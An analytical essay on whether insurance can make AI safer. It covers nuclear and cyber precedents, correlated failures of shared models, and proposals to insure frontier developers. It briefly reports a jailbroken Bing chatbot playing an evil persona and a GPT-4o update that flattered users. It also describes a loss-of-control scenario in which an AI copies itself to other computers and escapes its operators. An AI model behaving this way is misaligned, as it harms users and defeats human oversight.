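In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Other nuclear operators realised that a similar accident could cost them far more than their insurance would pay for damage to their own plants. They formed an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and backed it with a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL).

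INPO accredits operators' training programmes, collects reports of incidents and sends staff from other companies, who know where to look for trouble, to inspect each plant. Operators that do well pay less for insurance from NEIL. The operators own NEIL, so a careless member costs the rest money. Another meltdown would also turn the public against all of them.

Trout writes that critical safety incidents have since fallen by more than a factor of ten while each plant produces more energy, "in no small part thanks to insurers". The insurers' contribution is hard to separate from other causes, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators had just seen one of their peers lose a reactor. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

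There is better evidence that nuclear insurers can judge risk. A separate insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, covers harm to the public under the Price-Anderson Act. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those that score badly. Trout reports that the insurer's scores correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with INPO's safety index, which INPO usually keeps private.

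A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. In a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean serious core damage every four years, compared with every 200 years at the government's rate. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

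That result is striking for a risk with so little data, though it somewhat overstates the insurers' skill. Premiums include a charge for uncertainty, so accident rates inferred from them tend to be too high. The government's figure was so low that an insurer would have come closer to the true rate just by being cautious. Insurers can also price a risk correctly without reducing it.

### The case against cyber insurance

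Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance because the risk comes from software, a single fault can affect thousands of companies, and insurers often rely on what applicants tell them. People who doubt that insurers will make AI safer also use it as their main evidence.

Insurers have persuaded companies to buy security products. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of companies had bought at least one such product before an insurer approved them for coverage. In another, 76% had increased their security spending to apply. Both surveys came from firms that sell security products. Pain and Romanosky wrote for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurers, but they conclude that cyber insurance hasn't yet fulfilled its promise.

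Cyber insurance offers some convincing examples. The insurer Allianz turned away an airport that, among other weaknesses, didn't require a second proof of identity from people who logged in remotely. In March 2024 insurers warned their clients about a flaw in Citrix software and told them how to fix it before attackers could use it. Such help reaches only clients who pay attention, though. In one survey, nearly a third of respondents didn't know that their policy included free security services.

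Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that none of this did much to reduce cyber risk overall. They note that American companies had to report stolen personal data but could usually keep other attacks secret, and most did. Insurers therefore lacked data on those attacks, and early cyber policies covered little besides data breaches. Insurers later covered more but failed to foresee a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers then doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

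Insurers' questionnaires can also miss gaps in security. An insurer might ask whether a company requires a second proof of identity at login. The company can truthfully answer yes if it requires one for email but not for its backup server. An insurer could send an expert to check, but brokers and clients push for a quick, easy application, and an insurer that demands more loses business to its rivals. Schwarcz and Wolff say that most premiums therefore depend on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that secures its backup server pays about the same as before.

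Lawyers make it harder to learn from attacks. A company that has been attacked often calls a law firm first, and the firm helps choose the investigators. If the investigators write that the company ignored a known weakness, its customers may use the report to sue. Some lawyers therefore don't want the findings written down or shared. The insurer then pays the claim without learning which safeguard failed, and can't warn the next client. Keeping the findings secret lowers the cost of lawsuits but leaves everyone more exposed to the next attack. The Closed Claims Project worked because insurers opened their files.

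Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have more trouble reducing harm from AI than from cyberattacks. Security experts agree on some basic protections, while AI experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming. AI's role in a loss can also be hard to detect. For example, the victim of a cyberattack may never find out that an AI system wrote the malicious code. Schwarcz and Wolff are more optimistic about self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and happen often enough for insurers to collect data on them. For most other AI risks, they would start with laws that require companies to report incidents and safeguards.

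Trout replies that cyber insurers have begun to solve these problems. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on a few controls that every client must have. Trout concedes the point about lawyers and says that only clearer liability and disclosure laws will fix that problem.

The reply is fair, but the improvements came late. Insurers began selling cyber cover in the 1990s, but a group of large insurers did not form a company to pool their data until 2021. Trout and colleagues think that reinsurers could have lessened the ransomware surge by pressing for minimum controls sooner. If so, insurers failed for years to demand a well-known safeguard.

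### Whether insured companies are safer

Trout's main evidence that cyber insurers understand their market is the loss ratio, the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it earns. In 2017 the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks caused insured losses of about $3 billion, yet Trout reports a loss ratio of only 32.4% for that year. The ratio jumped in 2020 and 2021 and has since returned to its earlier level. Trout blames the jump on the pandemic, which sent office workers home before companies had secured their connections. Schwarcz and Wolff say the ransomware surge began in 2019, which suggests the pandemic wasn't the only cause.

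A steady loss ratio doesn't show that clients became safer. An insurer that collects $100 million and pays out $50 million has a ratio of 50%. If attacks double, and payouts and premiums double with them, the ratio is still 50%, although clients have suffered twice the harm. Trout takes a ratio below 40% to suggest that premiums are too high, so the 2017 figure could mean that customers overpaid. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits helped keep the ratio down, and that the ratio is weak evidence of whether insurers charge each client the right price.

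A survey of German businesses by the insurer HDI offers more direct evidence about safeguards. It covered about 1,100 people, most of them responsible for IT and insurance at small and medium-sized firms. *German SMEs face lower cyber losses, but risks stay high* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that firms that had taken preventive measures lost 33% less on average than those that hadn't. The average loss from a successful cyberattack was about €25,000, down from at least €68,000 in every earlier edition since 2022. An HDI manager said that better prevention might be one reason for the drop.

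The published results compare firms with and without safeguards, not firms with and without insurance. Even the comparison of safeguards may mislead, because firms that train their staff and back up their files may also be better run in ways that the survey didn't measure. Another result from the same survey may have a similar problem. Among firms that used cloud services, 31% had suffered an interruption after a cyber incident, compared with 14% of other firms. The cloud may have added some risk, but firms that use it probably also depend more on their computers and so have more to interrupt.

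Insured and uninsured firms also differ from the start. ZEW Mannheim's *Companies Insure Against Cyberattacks* describes a 2025 survey of about 1,200 German companies. Around 58% of chemical and pharmaceutical companies had cyber insurance, compared with about a quarter of media service providers, according to heise's *Protection against attacks*. A comparison of all insured firms with all uninsured ones would therefore partly reflect differences between industries.

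Selection could easily make insurance look better than it is. Suppose half of all firms have a 2% yearly chance of an attack and the other half 6%, and insurers accept only the first group. Insured firms would then suffer a third as many attacks as uninsured ones, even if insurers had not improved any firm's security.

However, the best available data suggest the opposite. Pain and Romanosky's report includes a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, who used records from a large American broker for 2019 to 2022. Firms with more past incidents or worse security scores from outside assessors were more likely to buy cover. The scores had no clear effect on which applicants got cover or what they paid. Insurers relied more on applicants' own survey answers and limited their exposure mainly by capping the cover.

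That looks like adverse selection, and it supports Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint about questionnaires. It also makes safer clients an unlikely explanation for the low loss ratios. Low limits, exclusions and higher premiums explain them more simply. Ning's results may not describe today's market, since insurers have adopted more scanning tools since 2022.

Ning found no evidence that firms became riskier after they bought insurance. Marsh's *MythBusters* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about ransomware. Marsh and the University of St. Gallen studied more than ten years of records from clients with revenue under $1 billion. They grouped firms whose attack rates had followed similar paths, then compared those that bought cyber insurance with those that didn't. Buying it didn't detectably raise the chance of an attack, and Marsh reported no decrease either.

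This design removes much of the selection problem, but not all of it, because the two groups started out alike but may have changed in other ways later. If a firm hired a security chief and bought insurance in the same year, the insurance would appear to have caused improvements that the chief made. Marsh sells cyber policies, so it had a reason to ask whether insurance attracts attackers and to publish a reassuring answer.

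By Trout's test, cyber insurance seems to have caused little moral hazard, but there is no good evidence that it made attacks less frequent. It may do more to limit the damage from attacks, since insurers supply experts who can contain them and restore data. Marsh plans to study severity next.

Comparing insured firms with uninsured ones would also miss any harm that insurance does to both. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that when insurers pay ransoms, they help criminals fund more attacks. If those attacks hit insured and uninsured firms equally, the comparison would show no difference between the two groups, even though both were worse off.

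### What the successes share, and how AI compares

In the more successful cases, investigators could find the cause of an accident and recommend a remedy that kept working. An oxygen monitor, for example, will keep catching the same breathing problem year after year. Defenses against cyberattacks can stop working because attackers change their methods when their targets improve. AI has both kinds of problem. A $200 limit on the refunds an AI system can issue works much like a circuit breaker, but attackers will look for a way around a filter against malicious instructions.

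AI also changes faster than wiring or reactors. Trout and colleagues estimate that developers can build an AI agent, deploy it and learn from its failures in about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants. Insurers could therefore learn much faster than they did from reactors, though the lessons will go out of date faster too. They can also test an AI system by attacking it, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a reactor.

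Shared evidence was central to progress in anaesthesia and nuclear power. AI insurers have no equivalent yet, but they could create one. American law lets insurers pool claims data, and Trout and colleagues point out that data on a chatbot's rate of false answers is less useful to a criminal than data on a company's security weaknesses. But insurers are reluctant to share because each hopes its own data will give it an advantage. Developers would also rather not report near misses, so Trout and colleagues think governments will have to require some disclosure.

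The trouble with lawyers could easily recur with AI agents. A transcript of an agent's disastrous advice would help other vendors prevent the same mistake, but it would also help the victim sue. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask for a detailed technical report before they settle a major claim. A vendor that fears lawsuits might prefer an insurer that doesn't ask for one, so this would work better if reinsurers required all the insurers they support to ask.

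The property insurers behind UL and the nuclear operators' mutual also had to pay for damage regardless of who was to blame. American workers' compensation laws had a similar effect in the 1910s by making employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, although machinery and working practices were changing anyway. Anaesthesia is a partial exception, because malpractice insurers made progress while patients still had to prove fault. AI performance policies pay regardless of blame, but AI liability policies mostly don't.

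Insurance is also more likely to reduce harm when the people who bear the losses can put pressure on careless firms. Trout finds that nearly all the best examples of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals, and even sceptics accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses. Frontier developers resemble nuclear operators in some ways, since there are few of them and a disaster at one would damage the others. The vendors that build agents are more like the buyers of cyber insurance, since there are a great many of them and a vendor that dislikes one insurer's requirements can try another.

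Insurers can sometimes reward safety work that customers don't see. INPO's scores stay mostly private, but insurers and other operators can act on what inspectors find. Car safety ratings show the advantage of publishing scores. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings, and manufacturers redesign their cars to score better. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the ratings. A public score for AI agents could work the same way if it measured something that prevents harm.

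Insurers rarely reduced harm on their own. Electrical codes gave UL's standards legal force, federal inspectors oversaw nuclear reactors, and a professional society wrote the rules for anaesthetists. This record supports using insurance alongside regulation much more strongly than it supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's suggestion that insurance could replace some regulation.

The record from other industries also offers little guidance on disasters that have never happened. Insurers studied electrical fires after buildings had burned, reviewed anaesthesia files after patients had died, and required better login security after ransomware had caused them large losses. Nuclear operators founded INPO after the accident at Three Mile Island, which destroyed a reactor but released little radiation. If the AI industry waits for a similar accident before it acts, it is assuming that its first major accident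 will be as mild.

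## Where private insurance ends

An insurer can learn from an accident only if it can pay the claims and stay in business. Insuring a thousand voice agents is manageable because each policy has a limit and the agents rarely fail in the same week. It is much harder if all thousand run on one model, because they could all fail when that model does. Private insurers offer almost no cover for a disaster that damages a whole country.

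### What makes a risk insurable

Economists and actuaries give roughly the same conditions for an insurable risk. An insurer wants many similar customers whose losses are mostly independent, so that total claims change little from year to year. It must be able to estimate how often losses happen and how much they cost. Insurer and customer need to agree on whether a loss has happened, and the loss should be an accident. The insurer must be able to pay the largest total it might owe, and customers must be willing to pay the premium this requires.

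Few risks meet every condition. A hurricane damages thousands of houses at once, but people still buy storm insurance. When a risk fails a condition, cover usually becomes smaller and more expensive before it becomes impossible.

| Condition | Routine agent errors | Failure of a widely shared model | Societal catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar customers | Yes | Yes | No, only a few developers could cause one |
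| Mostly independent losses | Mostly | No | No |
| Chance and cost can be estimated | Roughly, from tests | Barely | No |
| Clear when a loss has happened | Usually | Often disputed | Partly |
| Accidental | Usually | Usually | Might be an attack |
| Insurer can pay the largest total | Yes, with policy limits | Only with low limits or exclusions | No |
| Affordable premium | Yes | Not for full cover | No |

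Routine errors, such as a misquoted fee or a refund to the wrong caller, come closest to meeting the conditions. They may also be getting rarer per use of AI. Trout and colleagues report an estimate by AIUC that recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, which would mean that incidents per use fell by about 80% over the two years. They warn that the data are noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

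The worst incidents seem to be getting more expensive. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline a few hundred dollars, while the lawsuits over chatbot users' deaths could each settle for millions. Insurers need to hold more capital against rare, large losses than against frequent, small ones, even if the average yearly cost is the same.

### What correlation does to a premium

Insurers hold capital to cover losses in a bad year. European rules, for example, require enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. The investors who supply this capital want a return on it, and customers pay for that return in their premiums.

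Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit and a 1% chance a year of a full loss. It should expect to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $19 million in fewer than one year in 200. If one shared cause triggers every loss, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second. The table assumes that capital costs 10% a year and leaves out staff and other expenses.

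| | Independent losses | One shared cause | Three separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | $19 million | $1 billion | $333 million |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $9 million | $990 million | $323 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $0.9 million | $99 million | $32 million |
| Premiums needed in total | $11 million | $109 million | $42 million |

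To insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million, each customer pays about $11,000 if losses are independent and $109,000 if they share one cause. Few would buy cover at the higher price. In the last column, the customers are split evenly between three models that fail independently of each other. This lowers the price a lot, but it is still almost four times the price with independent losses.

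When losses are independent, selling 10,000 policies reduces the extra capital an insurer needs from about $9,000 a policy to about $2,700, because good and bad luck average out. But if the losses share a single cause, the extra capital stays at $990,000 a policy, however many the insurer sells.

Large reinsurers can partly protect themselves against this by holding the same capital against an AI failure and a Japanese earthquake, which are unlikely to happen in the same year, so the real price could be well below $109,000. But a failure serious enough to disrupt every business that uses AI would probably also reduce the value of the shares and bonds that insurers hold, just as the claims arrived.

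The 1-in-200 rule can also miss a rare shared cause of losses. Suppose each policy has a 0.9% chance of an independent loss, and a shared failure has a 0.1% chance of triggering all of them. Expected claims are still $10 million, but the 1-in-200-year figure is only $18 million because the shared failure happens once in 1,000 years. The insurer would charge slightly less than it would for purely independent losses, and the shared failure would bankrupt it. If the chance of that failure were 0.6% instead, the rule would require capital for the full $1 billion. The premium can therefore change tenfold depending on whether an expert estimates the chance of a model-wide failure at just above or just below one in 200, and nobody can yet estimate it that precisely.

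### How AI systems can fail together

Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for over 80% of the market that sells businesses access to general-purpose models. Elsewhere in the same report, they describe the figure as a share of deployments, which can differ from a share of spending because one large customer may spend as much as a thousand small ones. They also estimate that three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) supply about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. Nobody systematically tracks which insured agents depend on which suppliers, so an insurer may not know how many of its clients one outage would affect.

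A shared failure can happen without an outage. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, and withdrew the update a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. The service never went down, but the update affected every business that used it. If a customer had relied on the model's advice that week and the advice was bad, an insurer would have struggled to tell whether the update or an ordinary mistake was the cause.

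Tools built on top of the models can fail in the same way. Security researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer records from every agent built with Agentforce, from the software company Salesforce. As with most such flaws, they found it before anyone exploited it on a large scale.

Agents can also cause trouble by reacting to each other. In early 2023, people persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then read those posts in later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out. The damage was small, but agents that trade or move money could fall into similar loops. Trout and colleagues guess that at most 50 people in the world study failures among groups of agents full-time.

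Vendors whose agents share no technology still face the same courts, so a single appeal ruling that widened liability for AI advice could raise claims against every vendor at once. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

A new AI model can raise insurers' losses without malfunctioning. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company at first restricted access so that defenders could repair their systems. If criminals obtained a similar model, claims could rise across an insurer's whole cyber business, including from clients that don't use AI.

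Shared failures may be less likely than the market figures suggest. Each supplier offers several models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build on a model keep a rival supplier's model ready as a backup. Developers also fix flaws quickly and rebuild much of their technology every few months, so a hidden weakness has less time to spread. No shared failure of this kind has yet caused a major insured loss. But a backup helps far more with an outage, which everyone notices, than with bad advice that sounds right.

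### What happens when a policy excludes the model

Insurers now control these risks mainly by keeping coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars and by excluding failures of the underlying model. The exclusion makes cover much cheaper, as the correlation example shows. Suppose the 1% chance of a loss consists of a 0.4% chance that the vendor makes its own mistake and a 0.6% chance that the shared model fails. Full cover then costs each vendor about $109,000 a year, while a policy that excludes model failures costs about $4,600.

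The vendor now carries a 0.6% chance of losing $1 million uninsured, which costs it $6,000 a year on average. With the premium, its average cost is about $10,600 a year instead of $109,000. Almost any vendor would accept that deal, and without it most would probably have no cover at all.

The drawback is that the premium no longer reflects how safe the model is. The vendor's premium falls by about $2,300 if it halves its own mistakes, but doesn't change if it switches to a model that is half as likely to fail. Switching does reduce its uninsured losses by $3,000 a year on average, so it still has some reason to switch, but only if it knows which model is safer and has $1 million to lose.

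Covering model failures wouldn't necessarily fix this. In the earlier case, where one cause triggers every loss, suppose the developer cuts the model's yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.6%. The total premium drops only from $109 million to about $105 million, because the insurer still needs capital for a $1 billion loss. But if one vendor moved to an obscure model that was no safer but likely to fail at a different time, it would add almost nothing to the insurer's losses in the worst year, so its fair premium would be about $10,000 instead of $109,000. Correct pricing would therefore reward vendors far more for using unpopular models than for using safe ones. This would make the market less fragile, but it could also push vendors away from the safest model just because everyone else uses it.

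What remains covered also depends on how the exclusion is worded. In one passage, Trout and colleagues describe insurers excluding large-scale outages at a model supplier. In another, they recommend excluding losses from hallucinations, outages or systemic defects in the model. The first exclusion removes only events that hit many clients together, while the second would also remove most misquoted fees, which usually start as hallucinations. A hallucination on a single call isn't a correlated loss, so an insurer doesn't need to exclude it to protect its capital.

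A better-targeted exclusion would apply only when the same fault hits many policyholders at once. The insurer would then have to show that the losses shared a cause, which requires detailed logs from many clients. An insurer without such logs may prefer the broad exclusion because it is easier to enforce.

### The $50 billion boundary

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. They call the larger ones societal-scale risks. Examples include a biological attack planned with AI, the collapse of a power grid, and loss of control, in which people can no longer stop an advanced AI system from pursuing aims its developers didn't intend.

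The boundary is a rough estimate. Elsewhere, the same report suggests that private capacity runs out after the low tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, it puts American losses at tens of billions of dollars from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, about $150 billion from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and about $20 trillion from the COVID-19 pandemic.

These are losses to the whole economy, and insurers would pay only part of them. By the report's estimates, insurance covers between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses. If insurers covered 10% of a $200 billion AI disaster, they could probably manage the $20 billion bill. They would have far more trouble paying for a $60 billion disaster that was fully insured. So the limit of private insurance depends on how much cover people have bought as well as on the size of the disaster.

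Still, $50 billion is a lot compared with the premiums available to pay for it. Cyber insurers worldwide collect about $16 billion a year. Deloitte forecast that AI insurance premiums would reach at most $4.7 billion a year by 2032. A $50 billion claim would use up more than ten years of premiums at that level, even if insurers paid nothing else.

The price would also depend very little on safety. Suppose a developer wants $50 billion of cover against a disaster that has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected claim is $50 million a year. An insurer that means to pay needs the whole $50 billion available, which costs about $5 billion a year at a 10% cost of capital. The premium is then about 100 times the expected claim. If the developer halves the chance of the disaster, its premium falls by less than 0.5%. An insurer that could use the same capital for other risks would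 charge less, but most of the premium would still pay for capital.

Some of these disasters would fall under existing exclusions. Cyber insurers have learned, often from heavy losses, to exclude acts of war, attacks by foreign governments and failures of critical infrastructure. If a hostile government used an AI system to shut down a power grid, an insurer could invoke all three exclusions.

Loss of control is even harder to insure. There are no past cases for estimating how often it would happen or what it would cost. It might not have a clear date if a system had spent months copying itself to other computers before anyone noticed. The insurer could cap its losses only with a policy limit, which would leave nearly all of the damage uninsured.

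### How frontier developers cover themselves

An insurer can pool the risks of a thousand vendors, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If one of five such companies has a disaster, the premiums from the other four won't cover the losses.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits because insurers wouldn't fully cover AI risks, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), which summarised a Financial Times report. OpenAI had arranged some cover for new AI risks through the insurance broker Aon. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that people familiar with the policy disagreed about its size, but all said it fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims the company might face. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the Financial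 Times that insurers "don't yet have enough capacity" for companies that supply models. He said insurers couldn't afford a single mistake by one supplier that caused losses everywhere. Kalinich later co-authored the report by Trout and colleagues.

A developer can self-insure by setting money aside to pay claims against it. This keeps its incentive to be careful, since it pays for whatever goes wrong. But self-insurance adds no outside inspection, and it works only while there is enough money. A developer that relies on investors' funds may also run short just when it needs them, because a company in the middle of a disaster will find it hard to raise more.

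A captive is a more formal version of self-insurance, in which the developer sets up its own insurance company, pays it premiums and lets it handle claims. This can bring some discipline, because the captive has to price each risk and hold reserves. It can also buy reinsurance, which puts a reinsurer's money at stake. A captive that covers only its parent and buys no reinsurance brings much less discipline. It could give the developer a large discount for safety, but the discount would only move money from one part of the business to another. Trout thinks developers should not be allowed to use this kind of captive to meet a requirement to carry insurance.

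Anthropic has already had a loss much larger than the AI policies now on sale would cover. Its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books was 30 times the highest limit that AIUC advertises for AI agents. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover the full settlement.

However, the case is a poor test of whether insurance rewards safety. It concerned how Anthropic obtained books to train its models, and testing the models for dangerous behaviour would not have prevented it. An insurer would have learned more about this risk from Anthropic's lawyers than from a red team.

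The settlement shows how much a frontier developer can absorb. It came to about 9% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, which was $16.3 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A company of that size can pay for a $50 million accident itself, but it can't buy cover for a $50 billion one. Insurance could help it most with losses in between, but insurers have so far been unwilling to offer enough of that cover.

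### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published a Form S-1, the prospectus in which American companies selling shares to the public must describe the main risks to their business. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI developed or used without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (reported in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

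Anthropic also told investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm from an AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to EconoTimes, the company believes that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident.

More capital would solve insurers' lack of capacity, but not their lack of expertise. Even with enough money, they might not know how to price the risk or what safeguards to ask for. If so, a bigger insurance market would pay more victims but do little to make Anthropic safer.

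Companies have a strong reason to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, since shareholders may sue over any they leave out. So these passages are weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. They are better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic knows what its policies cover and what insurers have refused to sell it. The company also gains little by understating its cover just before it sells shares.

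Sellers also found indemnities with no maximum in the filing. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, such as those of an AI company's customers who face copyright claims. Indemnities can partly offset the exclusion of the model from vendors' policies. If a vendor's insurer won't pay for a fault in the model, the vendor may be able to claim from the developer, which then has a reason to prevent the fault. But many customers could claim at once, and the developer would then face the same $1 billion in losses in one year that the insurer had avoided. An indemnity for copyright claims also wouldn't cover the losses of a caller who got bad financial advice.

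Anthropic also mentions the rising cost of directors' and officers' insurance in the filing. That cost naturally rises when a company sells shares to the public, because thousands of new shareholders might sue. The increase is therefore weak evidence that insurers think Anthropic's models are becoming more dangerous.

After the sale, new shareholders will bear much of the uninsured risk, but they can lose only what they paid for their shares. People outside the company would bear any losses beyond what it could pay.

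### Whether a premium matters in a race

Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or withhold a model if tests showed a problem, and warned that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes. A rough calculation shows that an insurance discount is small compared with that harm.

Anthropic earned an average of about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If a new model would raise its revenue by 10%, delaying the release by a month for more tests would cost $270 million in revenue. Now suppose the company has a $50 million liability policy that costs $5 million a year, and the insurer offers a 40% discount for excellent safety, which is about the largest on record for nuclear plants. The discount would save $2 million, about as much as the revenue lost in five hours of delay. Even if only a tenth of the lost revenue would have been profit, the discount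 would pay for only about two days.

A 40% discount would make up for the whole month's lost revenue only if the premium were about $680 million. At the same price per dollar of cover, that premium would buy a limit of almost $7 billion. Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers work together, so a premium could one day matter to a frontier developer, though it is very unlikely to at today's limits.

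Owners have much more to lose than a premium. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private funding round, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Eliminating a one in 10,000 yearly chance of losing all of that would be worth about $97 million a year to them, even without insurance. A $2 million saving on premiums won't persuade managers to wait for more tests if that larger benefit doesn't.

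Developers sometimes slow down. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 and called for mandatory checks on AI. A company in a race has reason to call for mandatory checks, because a delay sets it back less if its rivals have to pass the same checks. Insurance premiums can't bind rivals in this way unless they all need the insurance.

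Customers can't easily force a frontier developer to buy insurance either. A bank can refuse to buy from an uninsured start-up, but the start-up can hardly demand that its model supplier be insured when three companies have most of the market.

A further problem is that rivals can copy safety research after one developer has paid the high upfront costs that Trout describes. Suppose a new way of detecting dangerous behaviour would cost one developer $100 million and prevent $30 million of expected losses at each of five developers. It would be worth $150 million in total, but the developer that paid for it would get only $30 million of that.

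An ordinary premium doesn't solve this, because the four developers that copied the method would get the same discount for adopting it as the one that paid for it. A single insurer that covered all five would save the full $150 million and could pay for the research itself, but only if its policies covered those losses, which today's limits largely prevent.

Some safety research pays for itself without insurance. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and easier to sell. Research that customers don't notice, such as checking whether a model would hide its aims during a test, needs outside support.

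An insurer's opinion could still influence a developer more than its premium does, because overconfidence is more dangerous in a race. If five companies independently judge whether a risky model is safe enough to release, the one that releases it is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger. An insurer has less reason to share the founders' enthusiasm, and its refusal to cover the model at any price might make the board reconsider. But a board that doesn't need insurance doesn't have to ask for a quote, so it may never learn the insurer's opinion.

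### Losses that nobody could claim for

Even if insurers could pay for a catastrophe, their policies might not cover most of the damage. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars over five years if insurers stopped covering AI, investors pulled out and businesses stopped adopting it. A restaurant that closed because its customers had lost their jobs would have no claim against the AI developer, and probably none on its own insurance.

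Insurers would fail in a large enough disaster, so someone whose house had burned down might hold a valid policy from a company that no longer existed. Governments can step in because they can tax and borrow on a scale no insurer can match, but they also need a working economy to tax.

In the extreme case, human extinction, nobody would be left to make or pay a claim, so extinction adds nothing to an insurer's expected claims, however likely it is. If a developer's new model raised the yearly chance of extinction from one in a million to one in 1,000 and left every other risk unchanged, the developer's insurer would have no financial reason to raise the premium.

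Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but argue that covering smaller risks that tend to go with it may help to control the risk of extinction. For example, an insurer that pays when an AI system escapes its operators' control for a day and damages a company's network has a reason to demand better containment, which might also stop a far more dangerous system. This works if dangerous systems tend to cause smaller accidents first. If a system caused no accidents until nobody could stop it, its insurer would have no claims to pay for years and would probably give the developer a discount.

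## Proposals to extend cover to catastrophic AI risk

Without intervention, insurers offer little cover for AI catastrophes, and frontier developers have little reason to buy it. Researchers have proposed requiring developers to buy insurance, having them insure each other, making them share the cost of a rival's disaster, and having the government pay for the largest losses.

Suppose five developers are the same size, and each could pay $40 billion before it ran out of money. One of them causes a disaster that costs $100 billion. The table shows how much each party would pay, in billions of dollars.

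| Design | Developer at fault | Outside insurer | Four rivals | Government | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Compulsory $2 billion policy | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Mutual with $4 billion from each developer | 40 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 44 |
| Shared liability | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| $20 billion industry pool, liability cap and government backstop | 4 | 0 | 16 | 80 | 0 |

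Victims recover everything under both shared liability and the capped pool, but the cap gives the developer much less financial reason to prevent a disaster. If the disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the developer's expected loss is $40 million a year under shared liability and $4 million with the cap. The other columns also matter, because anyone who might have to pay has a reason to check what the developer is doing.

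### A broad mandate and a narrow one

The benefit of compulsory insurance depends on who has to buy it and what insurers can exclude from cover. Trout compares a broad mandate with a narrow one.

The broad mandate applies to many developers and deployers and to many kinds of harm, most of them small. It requires about $100 million of cover. Policies may contain exclusions and may come from any insurer, including a pure captive, which insures only the company that owns it. Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business. They would probably exclude biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, set rough prices, and wait to learn more from claims. The largest companies, such as Google and Microsoft, would insure themselves through captives. The main benefit would be clarity, because insurers would remove AI risks from ordinary policies and sell separate cover for them.

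The narrow mandate, which Trout prefers, applies only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes. It requires at least $2 billion of cover, forbids the usual exclusions, bars pure captives and accepts only insurers with strong financial ratings. An insurer with that much money at risk on a handful of companies would have to study how a disaster might happen before it received its first claim.

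Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Above about $500 million, there might be no sellers. The buyers could afford these rates, though. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about what Anthropic earned every two days in the first half of 2026.

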